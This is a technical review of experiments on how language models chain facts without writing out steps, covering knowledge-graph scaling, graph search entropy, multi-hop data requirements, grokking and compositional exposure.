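A knowledge graph represents facts as links between entities. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Washington DC, is the capital of, USA). If a graph contains (Ahmed, father of, Bilal) and (Bilal, father of, Chadi), then (Ahmed, grandfather of, Chadi) must also be true. A triple that follows from others by a rule like this is deducible, and the rest are atomic.

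Wang and colleagues trained each model on an incomplete graph, with one triple per training example and no other text. For many families, the training data would include both father triples and the grandfather triple, so a model could learn the rule. For Ahmed's family, it would leave out the grandfather triple, and the model would be asked for it at test time. That is a two-hop question with Bilal as the bridge entity. It is harder than asking for the father of Bilal's father, because the model must also have learned which chain of relations "grandfather of" stands for. The rules in the experiments chain two to four links.

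The test has 1,000 questions. Each gives a head entity and a relation, with ten options for the tail, only one of them correct. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so guessing scores 10%. The experimenters also measured the test loss,

test loss = −(1/1,000) × Σ log P(correct tail | head, relation),

which is lower when the model gives the correct tails a higher probability.

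Each entity and relation appears as a random number, so a model reads something like "1254, 22, 765" and can't guess a nationality from a surname.

A program generated most of the graphs. It created random rules and some entities that satisfied each one, then added more entities one at a time. New entities were more likely to link to those that already had many links, so a few became hubs. At intervals, the program added links that the rules implied. It also checked that every test triple followed from triples in the training set. The usual graph had 10,000 entities, 100 relations, 50 rules and 100,000 training triples.

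Depending on how the wrong options were chosen, a model could still beat 10% without chaining facts, either by favouring hubs or by ruling out entities never seen with the relation.

### One change at a time

The models had the same design as LLaMA and came in 13 sizes, from 0.3 million to 1.34 billion parameters. Most experiments ran for 10,000 training steps with 1,024 triples per step, or about 10 million in total. On the usual graph, each fact therefore appeared about 100 times, always in identical form. Wang and colleagues first kept the graph fixed while they varied model size and the number of steps. They then varied one property of the graph at a time and compared model sizes again.

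| What changed | Range | Best accuracy | Optimal model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | up to 10,000 | about the same | fell, then stable from about 4,000 steps |
| Distinct triples | 10,000 to 100,000 | rose | rose |
| Relations | 10 to 100 | generally rose | rose |
| Rules | 5 to 50 | highest at 20 | barely changed |
| Ratio of deducible to atomic triples | 0.1 to 0.9 | rose, then levelled off | rose, then levelled off |
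| Entities (triples rose in step) | 1,000 to 10,000 | generally fell | rose |

Every run processed the same number of triples, so in the second row, where the graph had ten times as many distinct triples, each one appeared about 100 times instead of 1,000. Accuracy still rose, so a more complete graph helped more than extra repetition of a sparse one.

More surprisingly, some of the added relations improved accuracy even though they played no part in any rule that the test used. Wang and colleagues argue that with only a few relations, many chains of links coincide with a relation by chance, so the model can't tell a real rule from a coincidence. They explain the peak at 20 rules similarly, arguing that fewer rules lead to more coincidences, while more rules add to the ways in which a test triple might have to be derived.

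Adding entities probably hurt for the same reason, since those graphs had only 5 rules and 10 relations. The result might have been different with a richer set of rules.

The deducible triples in the training data give the model practice at the test task, much like the multi-hop questions that Yao, Du and colleagues train on in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. A model trained on real text may see far fewer such examples for any one rule.

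For a given graph, the best accuracy hardly depended on how long the models trained, and it stopped improving once a model was large enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data determined the maximum accuracy.

### The U-shaped curve

They first noticed a limit to the benefit of size on FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph taken from Google's Freebase database, with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. After 10,000 steps, or about 33 passes through the data, accuracy on unseen triples was slightly lower for models above a certain size. As models got larger, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the loss on the training triples kept falling.

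So the largest models had learned the stated facts best but were still no better at inferring the missing ones, which poor recall can't explain. They had overfitted, fitting the training examples so closely that they did worse on new ones.

Loss rises partly because the model becomes more confident in wrong answers. If a model assigns 20% probability to the correct tail and 80% to a wrong one, its loss is 1.6. If further training lowers the correct tail's probability to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6, even though the model's answer was wrong both times. This may be why the U shape is clearer in the loss curve than in the accuracy curve.

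The U appears when models of different sizes have all trained for a long time. A larger model can reach the same lowest loss as the best smaller one, but then gets worse if training continues. If the experimenters stop it early enough, the right-hand side of the U flattens out. The published version accordingly defines the optimal model size as the smallest one that is good enough,

N*(G) = the smallest N for which some model with N parameters has a test loss within ε of the best possible on graph G,

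where ε is a small tolerance. With limited training this size can be larger, because a small model may need more steps to reach its best loss. Wang and colleagues prove that it settles at a fixed value as training continues, provided that every smaller model falls short by a clear margin.

### What changed between the versions

The April 2025 preprint defined the optimal size as the one with the lowest test loss and claimed that "overparameterization can impair reasoning performance due to excessive memorization". A revision titled *Do Larger Language Models Generalize Better?* kept this claim. Slides for an earlier talk, *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?*, described the FB15K-237 result as "U-shaped instead of power law".

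The abstract of the ICML version no longer contains the claim. It concludes that, with enough training, smaller models can reach the same minimum loss as larger ones. In a March 2026 talk, Wang described the method as training for a long time with early stopping, then finding the smallest model size that reaches the best loss.

The published version sensibly makes a considerably weaker claim. According to the preprint, a developer whose model was too large for the data would need a smaller one, but according to the published version, the developer could keep the large model and stop training sooner, though the extra parameters would not help. Forecasters would also expect out-of-context reasoning on fixed data to level off as models grow, rather than decline.

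Even the milder claim depends on how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size and did not use weight decay, a common technique that discourages memorisation by pulling the weights towards zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that repeating a fixed set of 200 million tokens too many times also led to overfitting, and says that adding parameters probably does too. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut its measure of overfitting by about 70%. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) adds that larger models need more weight decay when data repeats. Batch size may also matter, since *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches can give a lower loss on repeated data.

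Tuning weight decay for each model size might therefore make the right-hand side of the U much flatter, even without early stopping. The larger models might also reach a lower loss than any model in these experiments. If so, the ceiling would partly reflect the training method, and the optimal size would be larger.

Depth is another complication because Wang and colleagues varied both the width and the number of layers, and not always in the same direction. Their 5.3-million-parameter model has eight layers, while their 10.5-million-parameter model has four. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* offers some evidence that overfitting depends on the number of stored parameters. Running the same layers repeatedly made a network effectively deeper without adding parameters, but hardly changed how much weight decay it needed.

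### Graph search entropy

The optimal size rose with the number of triples, relations and entities, so Wang and colleagues looked for one measure of a graph's complexity that would predict it. They imagine somebody wandering through the graph from entity to entity and ask how much information each step produces. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

H(G) = N_e × (log λ + Hʳ(G)).

N_e is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each entity that records which entities are linked. The number of possible walks through the graph grows by a factor of about λ with each extra step, so log λ is the information needed to specify each step. If every entity had ten outgoing links, λ would be 10 and specifying each step would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

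Hʳ(G) is the uncertainty about which relation the next step follows,

Hʳ(G) = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sʳᵢⱼ log Sʳᵢⱼ.

Here ρᵢ is the share of time that a very long walk spends at entity i, and Sʳᵢⱼ is the probability that a step from i follows relation j. The walk has the highest possible entropy, so all long paths are about equally likely. If each entity's ten links were split evenly among five relations, Hʳ(G) would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A graph with 10,000 such entities would have a graph search entropy of about 56,000 bits.

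H(G) is safer to treat as an index of complexity than as a count of bits in the ordinary sense, because adding Hʳ(G) counts some information twice. When two entities share only one link, knowing where the walk goes next is enough to identify the relation it followed.

H(G) predicts the optimal size fairly well. Across the generated graphs, a linear fit accounted for 85% of the variation in optimal size (R² = 0.85). The optimal size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of H(G). At that rate, the graph in the example needs about 7 million parameters. The number of triples alone would be a poorer predictor, because adding relations raised the optimal size even when the number of triples stayed the same. According to Wang and colleagues, the number of rules has little effect on H(G), which would explain why it barely changed the optimal size.

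They then calculated H(G) for FB15K-237, which they had not used in the fit. The predicted optimal size was very close to the observed one. This is encouraging because FB15K-237 is a real graph that wasn't designed around a set of rules, but it is only one check.

The preprint and the published version give the same slope and R², although they define the optimal size differently. In both, Wang and colleagues determined the optimal size after 10,000 steps. The two definitions should give about the same size if every model above the minimum has started to overfit by then.

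The published version adds a proof that the optimal size is proportional to H(G), up to constant factors. The proof assumes, among other things, that the entities' names carry no shared meaning and that each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. It does not yield the figure of 124. To show that a model of the right size exists, Wang and colleagues construct a one-layer network that looks up a stored set of likely answers for each entity, without chaining any facts. The theorem therefore concerns how much space the answers take up, and explains little about how a model reasons its way to them.

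### Why 0.008 bits is not comparable with 2 bits

One bit per 124 parameters is about 0.008 bits per parameter, roughly 1/250 of the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored. This ratio doesn't show that reasoning over a fact takes 250 times as many parameters as storing it, because the two kinds of bits measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the information needed to generate the facts, while graph search entropy describes a walk through a graph that already exists. Wang compared the two figures in her talk and concluded that reasoning is far more demanding than memorisation. The paper suggests more cautiously that reasoning is harder, and notes the difference between the two measures.

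The example graph shows how much this matters. It has 100,000 triples, and picking each tail from 10,000 entities takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's method, the graph therefore contains up to 1.3 million bits, over 20 times its graph search entropy. Storing it would take about 1.3 million parameters at 1 bit each, the rate they found for 100 exposures, or about 670,000 at 2 bits each. Reasoning over it takes about 7 million by Wang and colleagues' slope. The ratio is then between five and ten, which is a long way from 250. (This is rough arithmetic for an evenly connected graph. Hubs would raise λ, and with it the number of parameters needed for reasoning.)

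### From small graphs to web text

Real names carry meaning, unlike random numbers, so a model that knows something about French cities in general needs less capacity to store each one. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit for natural language. They also trained models on sentences instead of bare triples, which they produced with templates or GPT-4. One triple became "American History X is featured under the drama film genre on Netflix." The results were noisier with sentences than with triples.

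The repetition is less artificial than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a web corpus may also state the same fact several times in a single pass. But the wording on the web usually varies, while each triple is identical every time. Varied wording made a large difference in the biography experiments.

Scale is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to language models. On the usual graph, the largest model had over 13,000 parameters per distinct fact. A compute-optimal language model has about one parameter per 20 tokens of text, and most of those tokens are not exact repeats. Wang and colleagues say their results do not apply directly to pretraining on large text corpora, but they think the results might become useful when very large models train on data that covers nearly all of the underlying graph.

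Larger web corpora contain more entities, relations and links, and in these experiments an increase in any of these raised the optimal model size. A developer who increased model size and data together might therefore never reach the point where extra parameters stop helping. The larger model would outperform the smaller one and would need its extra parameters to do so, but part of the improvement would come from the additional facts.

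## Chains of two, three and four facts: model size against training examples

The knowledge-graph experiments varied the model and the graph one at a time. Yao and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied both the model's size and the number of chained questions it trained on. For chains of up to four facts, their experiments come close to covering the full grid of model sizes and data amounts needed to compare the two.

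Each fact links two invented people, for example "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The people are divided into five equal tiers, and each person has one fact for every relation (instructor, teacher, advisor and so on), which links them to a random person in the next tier. A person's profile is a short paragraph containing all the facts about them. The small dataset has 250 people and 10 relations, or 2,500 facts, and the large one has 500 people and 20 relations, or 10,000 facts.

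The training data contained all the profiles, plus a random sample of questions about people in the bottom tier. One two-hop question was "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to give the name immediately. The test used questions left out of the sample, usually 3,000 of them, so memorising the training answers was not enough. A model that guessed among the people in the right tier would score 2% on the small dataset and 1% on the large one.

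### How many questions each chain length takes

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, from scratch. They set a base budget of 4,000 two-hop questions for the small dataset and 20,000 for the large one, and tried multiples of it for longer chains. They counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that reached this level.

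| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Multiple of base budget | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 or fewer | 1 | 80% or less |
| Small | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 40% |
| Small | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 20 | 16% |
| Large | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 1 | 50% or less |
| Large | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100 | 12.5% |

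Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Their results fit that, but they tested only three chain lengths and did not look for the minimum amount of data needed at two hops. The data budgets they tested are also far apart. On the large dataset, four-hop accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million questions and 100% with 2 million, so the threshold could lie anywhere between the two.

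Each model trained for 20,000 steps whatever the budget (40,000 for four hops on the large dataset), so a larger budget meant more distinct questions and fewer repeats of each. It probably also meant fewer exposures to each profile, because profiles made up 250 of the 4,250 training texts at the small dataset's base budget but only 250 of 80,250 at 20 times that budget. Accuracy still rose, so the improvement must have come from exposures to compositional questions rather than from more exposures to the single facts.

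### Relation combinations

A longer chain makes a question harder because the model has to combine more facts and because there are more possible combinations of relations (20⁴, or 160,000, per person for four hops on the large dataset). To find out which matters more, Yao and colleagues kept the chains at four hops but allowed only 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 relations in each of the first two positions. With one relation allowed in each, the base number of 20,000 training questions was enough, instead of 2 million. The number needed rose rapidly as they allowed more relations. They attribute the need for more training questions mainly to the number of combinations.

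The experiment shows that the number of combinations matters a great deal, but it may also have shortened the chains. If the first two relations never change, they always lead from Jennifer to the same person two tiers up. A model could learn that one link for each of the 100 people in the bottom tier and treat the rest as a two-hop question. There are then 40,000 possible questions, exactly as many as in the two-hop task, which was also solved with the same budget.

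The order of the questions can matter as much as their number. Yao and colleagues gave a model 32,000 two-hop questions, 100,000 three-hop questions and 100,000 four-hop questions from the large dataset. Four-hop accuracy was 3.7% when all the questions were present from the start, but 100% when training began with two-hop questions and added the longer ones in stages. The questions and the total number of steps were the same in both cases. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives theoretical support for this on a related task. It proves that, for a broad class of learning methods with realistic computing power, the number of examples must grow exponentially with chain length if the learner sees only final answers. Polynomial growth is enough if the examples come in a suitable easy-to-hard order.

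### Three model sizes

Yao and colleagues repeated the small-dataset experiments using the GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large architectures, which have about 355 million and 770 million parameters. The table shows accuracy at each multiple of the base budget.

| Task | Budget | Small (124 million) | Medium (355 million) | Large (770 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 1 × | 5.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
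| 3 hops | 2 × | 12.6% | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| 3 hops | 5 × | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 5 × | 6.7% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 4 hops | 10 × | 9.2% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| 4 hops | 20 × | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

At 10 times the base budget, a sixfold increase in parameters raised four-hop accuracy by 1.8 points. Doubling the number of questions raised the small model's accuracy by 87 points. Models of all three sizes passed 80% accuracy at the same budgets.

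The small model's figures are averages of three runs, while the two larger models were run only once. The small model's runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points at 20 times the budget, so its 3-point deficit there is weak evidence of a real difference. The only large gap is 22.0% against 12.6%, at three hops with twice the base budget. The largest model may need somewhat fewer questions than the others, but the budgets are so widely spaced that the table might not show a reduction of less than half.

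All of these models also had ample room for the facts. The 2,500 facts contain about 14,000 bits, and the answers to all 80,000 four-hop questions contain about another 450,000. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could store several hundred times as much. Unlike in web pretraining, no other text took up that space. The experiment therefore shows that parameters beyond what the facts require do little to replace missing examples. It doesn't show how a model would do if it barely had room for the facts.

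Ordinary pretraining did not remove the data requirement. Yao and colleagues finetuned the released GPT-2 small on the same questions. On the large dataset, it needed 10 and 100 times the base amount of data, the same as the model without pretraining. On the small dataset, it needed more than that model did, and scored only 23.8% on four-hop questions with 20 times the base amount. They suspect that untuned settings and an older way of encoding word positions hurt its performance.

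Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, compared size and data over a wider range. Their two-hop task uses two random functions. The first turns two symbols into an intermediate symbol, and the second turns that and a third symbol into the answer. They measured how many examples a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on new combinations. With n symbols, this number grew as n^2.26 for two hops and n^2.58 for three, so doubling n multiplied it by about 4.8 and 6.0 respectively. The exponents stayed the same for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

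They also derived the two-hop exponent for a learner that works purely by substitution, treating two pairs of symbols as interchangeable once it has seen them give the same answers in m different contexts. Such a learner needs about n^(2.5 − 0.5/m) examples, whatever its size. For m = 2 the exponent is 2.25, very close to the measured 2.26.

Larger models could still need less data with a constant exponent, since needing half as many examples at every n would leave the exponent unchanged. The training data in this task never states the single facts, so the models learn the two steps only from finished combinations. The result is therefore good evidence about learning to combine, but less direct evidence about combining facts from separate documents.

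### Layers and parameters

GPT-2 large has 36 layers and the small model has 12, so the comparison of three sizes changes depth and parameter count together. Yao and colleagues also trained much shallower models on the small dataset, using the training budgets that had been enough for the 12-layer model.

| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
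| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

They describe these runs as preliminary. Removing layers also removes parameters, but relatively few. At this width, each layer has about 7 million parameters and the table of word vectors about 39 million, so going from two layers to five raises the total from roughly 53 million to 74 million. That increase is unlikely to explain why three-hop accuracy rose from 13% to 100%, since a sixfold increase barely improved accuracy in models with at least 12 layers. The number of layers is the more likely cause, though adding layers seems to stop helping once a model has enough of them.

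Yao and colleagues found a reason for this inside a 12-layer model that had learned four-hop questions. They replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from a question with a different bridge entity, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first bridge entity had its main effect in the first layer, changing the second had its effect in the second and third layers, and changing later ones had its effect in deeper layers. The model looks up the people in the chain one after another in successively deeper layers, so a longer chain needs more layers.

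Looped models separate depth from parameter count more cleanly, because they add depth by passing the text through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped models generally learned three-hop questions from fewer examples than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The extra passes helped without adding parameters, though each one takes more compute.

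### A lower bound on depth

Yao and colleagues also proved that, under one assumption, a model that answers k-hop questions must have at least

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

layers. Here p is the number of bits in each number the model computes with, d is its width (how many numbers represent each word), and H is the number of attention heads per layer, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

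The proof counts bits. In these questions the relations come before the name, so the model reads "the teacher of the instructor of" before it knows whom the question is about. The attention heads must then carry what it has worked out about the relations to the last four words, and they can carry at most 4LpdH bits in total. For a suitable set of relations, there are at least 1.5^k chains of length k, and distinguishing them takes more than k/2 bits. So 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives the bound.

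The assumption is that the words the attention heads draw on do not depend on the name in the question. If they did, the heads could retrieve different information about the relations for different people, and the count would no longer hold. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way for name-dependent attention to help, but they leave open whether the bound holds without it.

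The bound is extremely loose for real models. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and H = 12, and with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the bound for any chain of fewer than a million facts. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a fixed-width model's depth must eventually grow in proportion to chain length in the worst case, but it cannot explain why three-hop questions took four layers.

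Other theoretical results suggest that depth need not grow so fast. The model in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* doubles the length of the chain at each layer, covering one step after the first layer, two after the second and eight after the fourth. This is consistent with the bound, because the task is different and the bound allows very long chains if the model is wide. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a direct trade-off between width and depth. In its constructions, a model that doesn't write out its steps needs either a layer wide enough to hold every fact or word vectors whose length grows as Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations and k is the number of hops. With 10 relations, Rᵏ is 100 for two hops and 10,000 for four. Extra parameters could therefore replace extra layers in principle, but the number needed would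 rise with the number of relation combinations, which also increased Yao and colleagues' data requirement.

### The ratio of combined facts to single facts

Because Yao and colleagues kept the facts fixed, every increase in their budget also increased the number of questions per fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had already separated the two for two-hop questions. (This is a different team from the one behind the knowledge-graph study.) They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a random graph with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. The training data contained all the atomic facts and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them, which they call inferred. The quantity they varied was

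φ = (inferred facts in training) / (atomic facts available for combination).

At a ratio of φ = 7.2, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was nearly 100%. This long delay between memorising the training data and generalising from it is called grokking. A higher ratio shortened the delay, and at φ = 18 the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

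Wang and colleagues then kept φ at 9 and changed the number of entities, so that atomic and inferred facts grew together. The delay, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, so adding more facts at the same ratio brought no benefit. Because every entity has 20 facts, the ratio determines both how often the training data combines each fact and the share of all possible combinations that the model sees, which is about 38% at φ = 7.2 and 95% at φ = 18. We can't tell from this experiment which of the two matters. Neither has a universal threshold. In Yao and colleagues' small dataset, going from three hops to four raised the required number of questions per fact from 8 to 32 and lowered the required share of combinations from 40% to 16%.

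Larger models behaved the same way as smaller ones at each of the three ratios Wang and colleagues tried, but needed fewer training steps. Comparing sizes after a fixed and fairly short training run could therefore easily mislead, because the larger model would have a higher composition rate even though the smaller one might only need more training.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much a model has to store. If it memorises everything at φ = 7.2, it stores 8.2 items for each atomic fact, the fact itself and 7.2 combinations. If it chains facts, it needs at most two copies of each, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Training favours compact solutions, partly because of weight decay, so the model eventually switches to chaining. When they strengthened weight decay, the switch came sooner.

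Real text may do much less to push a model from memorising inferred facts to deriving them. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) began with 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts about places, a ratio of 0.5, so memorising them all requires storing only 1.5 items per atomic fact. The lowest ratio at which Wang and colleagues saw even slow grokking was 3.6. The paper therefore used a language model to write more facts of both kinds until the ratio reached 8. Web text probably combines most obscure facts very rarely, though a small sample from one question set can't establish that. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the importance of the delay before grokking. It reports that a model given enough atomic and inferred facts can learn to chain them equally well without the long extra training, which again makes the composition of the data the deciding factor.

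### Facts that training never combines

Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the atomic facts, which the model learned individually but never saw combined with other facts. Accuracy on two-hop questions about these facts stayed at zero at every ratio and data size. With 2,000 entities and φ = 7.2, they continued training to 2 million steps and still saw no improvement. Their explanation is that the model stores a second copy of a fact in its upper layers only if some training example uses the fact as a second hop, so the copy is missing when a test question needs it. The second-hop failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* fit this explanation, because the same models eventually answered questions whose first fact had never been combined with another in training.

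Adding parameters does not clearly help. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found that the gap between trained and held-out two-hop questions grew with parameter count in most cases. When Wang and colleagues made a model's last four layers share weights with its first four, the model could use the same stored facts for both hops, and it began to answer questions about facts that had never been combined in training. It had about half as many layer parameters as the version without sharing, which had failed on these questions.

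The other remedy changes only the data. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard eight-layer model and trained it on each individual fact a second time, with a filler symbol in front so that the fact sat where the second hop of a question would be. On a graph of 200 entities, accuracy on facts that had never been combined in training rose from near zero to perfect. The extra examples contained no new combinations, but the model still needed ordinary two-hop examples about other facts. Those other facts also had to appear in the new format, or the improvement disappeared.

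## Facts learned separately and never seen combined

Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model never learned to combine facts that its training data had only stated separately. But those facts were random symbols and made up just 5% of the total. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim, Martí and colleagues, runs a similar test with English biographies, using training text that never combines the facts about half of the people. It suggests that models must see facts combined in pretraining to do multi-hop reasoning without written steps. If so, using a larger model or stating the single facts more often would not help with people whose facts are never combined in the training text.

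### Exposed and unexposed people

Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people and gave each one the six attributes used in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, plus one friend and one enemy from the same set of people. Each person has five biographies that differ in wording and sentence order. A two-hop question might ask for the birth city of Marcus Halloway's friend. The friend, Delia Crane, is the bridge entity.

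Of the 100,000 people, half appear only in biographies. The other half also appear in extra pretraining text that combines their facts. Each person's friends and enemies come from the same half as that person, so nobody in the biography-only half appears in the combined text, even as someone's friend or enemy.

The combined text can be an ordinary sentence or a knowledge-graph triple, and it can name the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") or leave it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). In most conditions, this text makes up 70% of each training batch, and biographies of everyone make up the other 30%.

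The experimenters pretrained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, then finetuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining exposed people and on all the unexposed ones. Finetuning on two-hop questions about unexposed people would have given the model the exposure the experiment was meant to withhold. Testing on the exposed people left out of finetuning shows whether the model can answer questions it hasn't practised.

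| Extra pretraining text | Exposed: single facts | Exposed: two hops | Unexposed: single facts | Unexposed: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Triples, bridge unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Triples, bridge named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
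| Sentences, both versions | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Triples, both versions | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of the above | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people stayed at chance in every condition, and the GPT-2 model's composition rate for them was zero in all nine conditions with extra text. Poor recall explains at most some of these failures. The GPT-2 model recalled 97% of unexposed people's facts only when there was no two-hop text. With triples that left out the bridge entity, its recall fell to 40%, probably because biographies were a smaller share of the training text. But in the same condition, a Llama-style model of the same size recalled 99% of their facts and answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about them.

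The exposed people had far more text about them, but this was not enough to explain their advantage. With a 30/70 mix, about 85% of the training text concerns the exposed half, nearly six times as much as concerns the unexposed half. The imbalance was just as large when the extra text always named the bridge entity, and two-hop accuracy for exposed people was then 2%.

Text that names the friend is surprisingly useless, even though it states both facts and links them, probably for a reason similar to the one that made facts unusable in the biography experiments. Once the model has read "Delia Crane", it can predict "Ashford" from her name and does not have to infer it from Marcus. So a document that contains both facts does not necessarily give the model practice at chaining them.

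### Did the model chain facts about anyone?

Reasoning may contribute little to the scores for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of finetuning, but they do not say they kept the matching combined facts out of pretraining. Each person has 16 two-hop facts, so the exposed half has 800,000. The sentences that left out the bridge entity added about 70 million distinct tokens, or about 87 per two-hop fact, and the sentence about Marcus's friend takes only about a dozen. Most of the answers therefore probably appeared outright in the pretraining data, many times each.

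Three-hop accuracy supports the same interpretation. It was 1% or 2% for exposed people in every condition, and pretraining contained no three-hop text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text creates associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

Some of their other figures are hard to square with chaining. In the best condition, the composition rate for exposed people outside finetuning was 60%, below their overall two-hop accuracy of 76%. A model that chains facts should do better on questions whose facts it recalls. A breakdown by attribute also has the model naming the right friend only 60% of the time in that condition, so it apparently knew some friends' birth cities better than it knew who the friends were. (Neither 60% figure is compatible with 99% recall overall, so the paper probably measured these quantities in different ways.)

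The training data also did little to favour chaining over memorisation. In the grokking experiments, the ratio that mattered was φ, the number of combined facts divided by the number of single facts. Here φ is 16/8, or 2, which is below the lowest value at which Wang and colleagues saw even slow grokking. Karmim and colleagues cite those experiments to support calling their 30/70 mix favourable to composition, but that mix measures shares of the text, not numbers of facts. If the attributes carry as many bits as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, memorising all 800,000 combinations takes roughly 8 million bits, about 3% of what 124 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each.

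This weakens the claim that exposure is necessary. If the model never learned to chain facts about anyone, its failure on unexposed people can't show that chaining does not transfer to new people. Karmim and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio per condition and two relations, so they could not tell whether a richer set of combinations would have taught the model to chain facts. They also leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in long natural documents could substitute for explicit combinations.

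The size comparison has a similar gap. After finetuning on both single-fact and two-hop questions, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters recalled 93%, 94% and 94% of unexposed people's facts, and all three scored 1% on two-hop questions. A sixfold increase in parameters therefore did not produce chaining when pretraining had no examples of it. But the paper lists the two larger models only with pretraining on plain biographies, with no combined text, so it doesn't test whether a larger model would generalise better from the exposed half to the unexposed half. Karmim and colleagues argue that no number of parameters can supply a missing training signal. That is surely true, but they assume the signal has to concern the particular person, which is the question at issue.

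### The first hop and the second

Unexposed people have unexposed friends, so both hops of every question about them use facts that the training text never combined. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately. They adapted Wang and colleagues' data and kept φ at 7.2, high enough for a model to learn new combinations, so their experiment avoids the objection above.

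Their eight-layer model first memorised its training data and then, as in the grokking experiments, learned to combine facts in new ways when it had seen those facts in other combinations. With much more training, it began to answer questions whose first fact had only appeared alone, but it never learned to answer questions whose second fact had only appeared alone.

Ye and colleagues then removed certain facts from the second position only. The training data still included these facts on their own and as first hops in other questions. The model failed whenever a test question needed one of them as a second hop, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. Partway through training, the more often a fact had appeared in the second position, the better the model did on new questions that needed it. Since the facts are random symbols, fame or general knowledge can't explain the difference.

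How often a model sees a fact combined with other facts in training (compositional exposure) varies separately from how often it sees the fact at all. Compositional exposure also depends on the fact's position in the chain of reasoning. A model might read a fact a thousand times and never see it used as the second hop.

These models read from left to right. In Ye and colleagues' format, a single-fact question gives an entity and a relation, and a two-hop question starts with the same two symbols and adds another relation. The model's internal state after the first two symbols is therefore the same for both questions, so practice on single facts also trains the first hop. The second hop doesn't benefit in this way, because the model must look up a fact about an entity that is not in the text.

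The success with first hops appeared when 80% of the facts were available for combination, but not when only 50% or 30% were. Karmim and colleagues split their people evenly between exposed and unexposed, so their model might have failed even if the unexposed people had had exposed friends.

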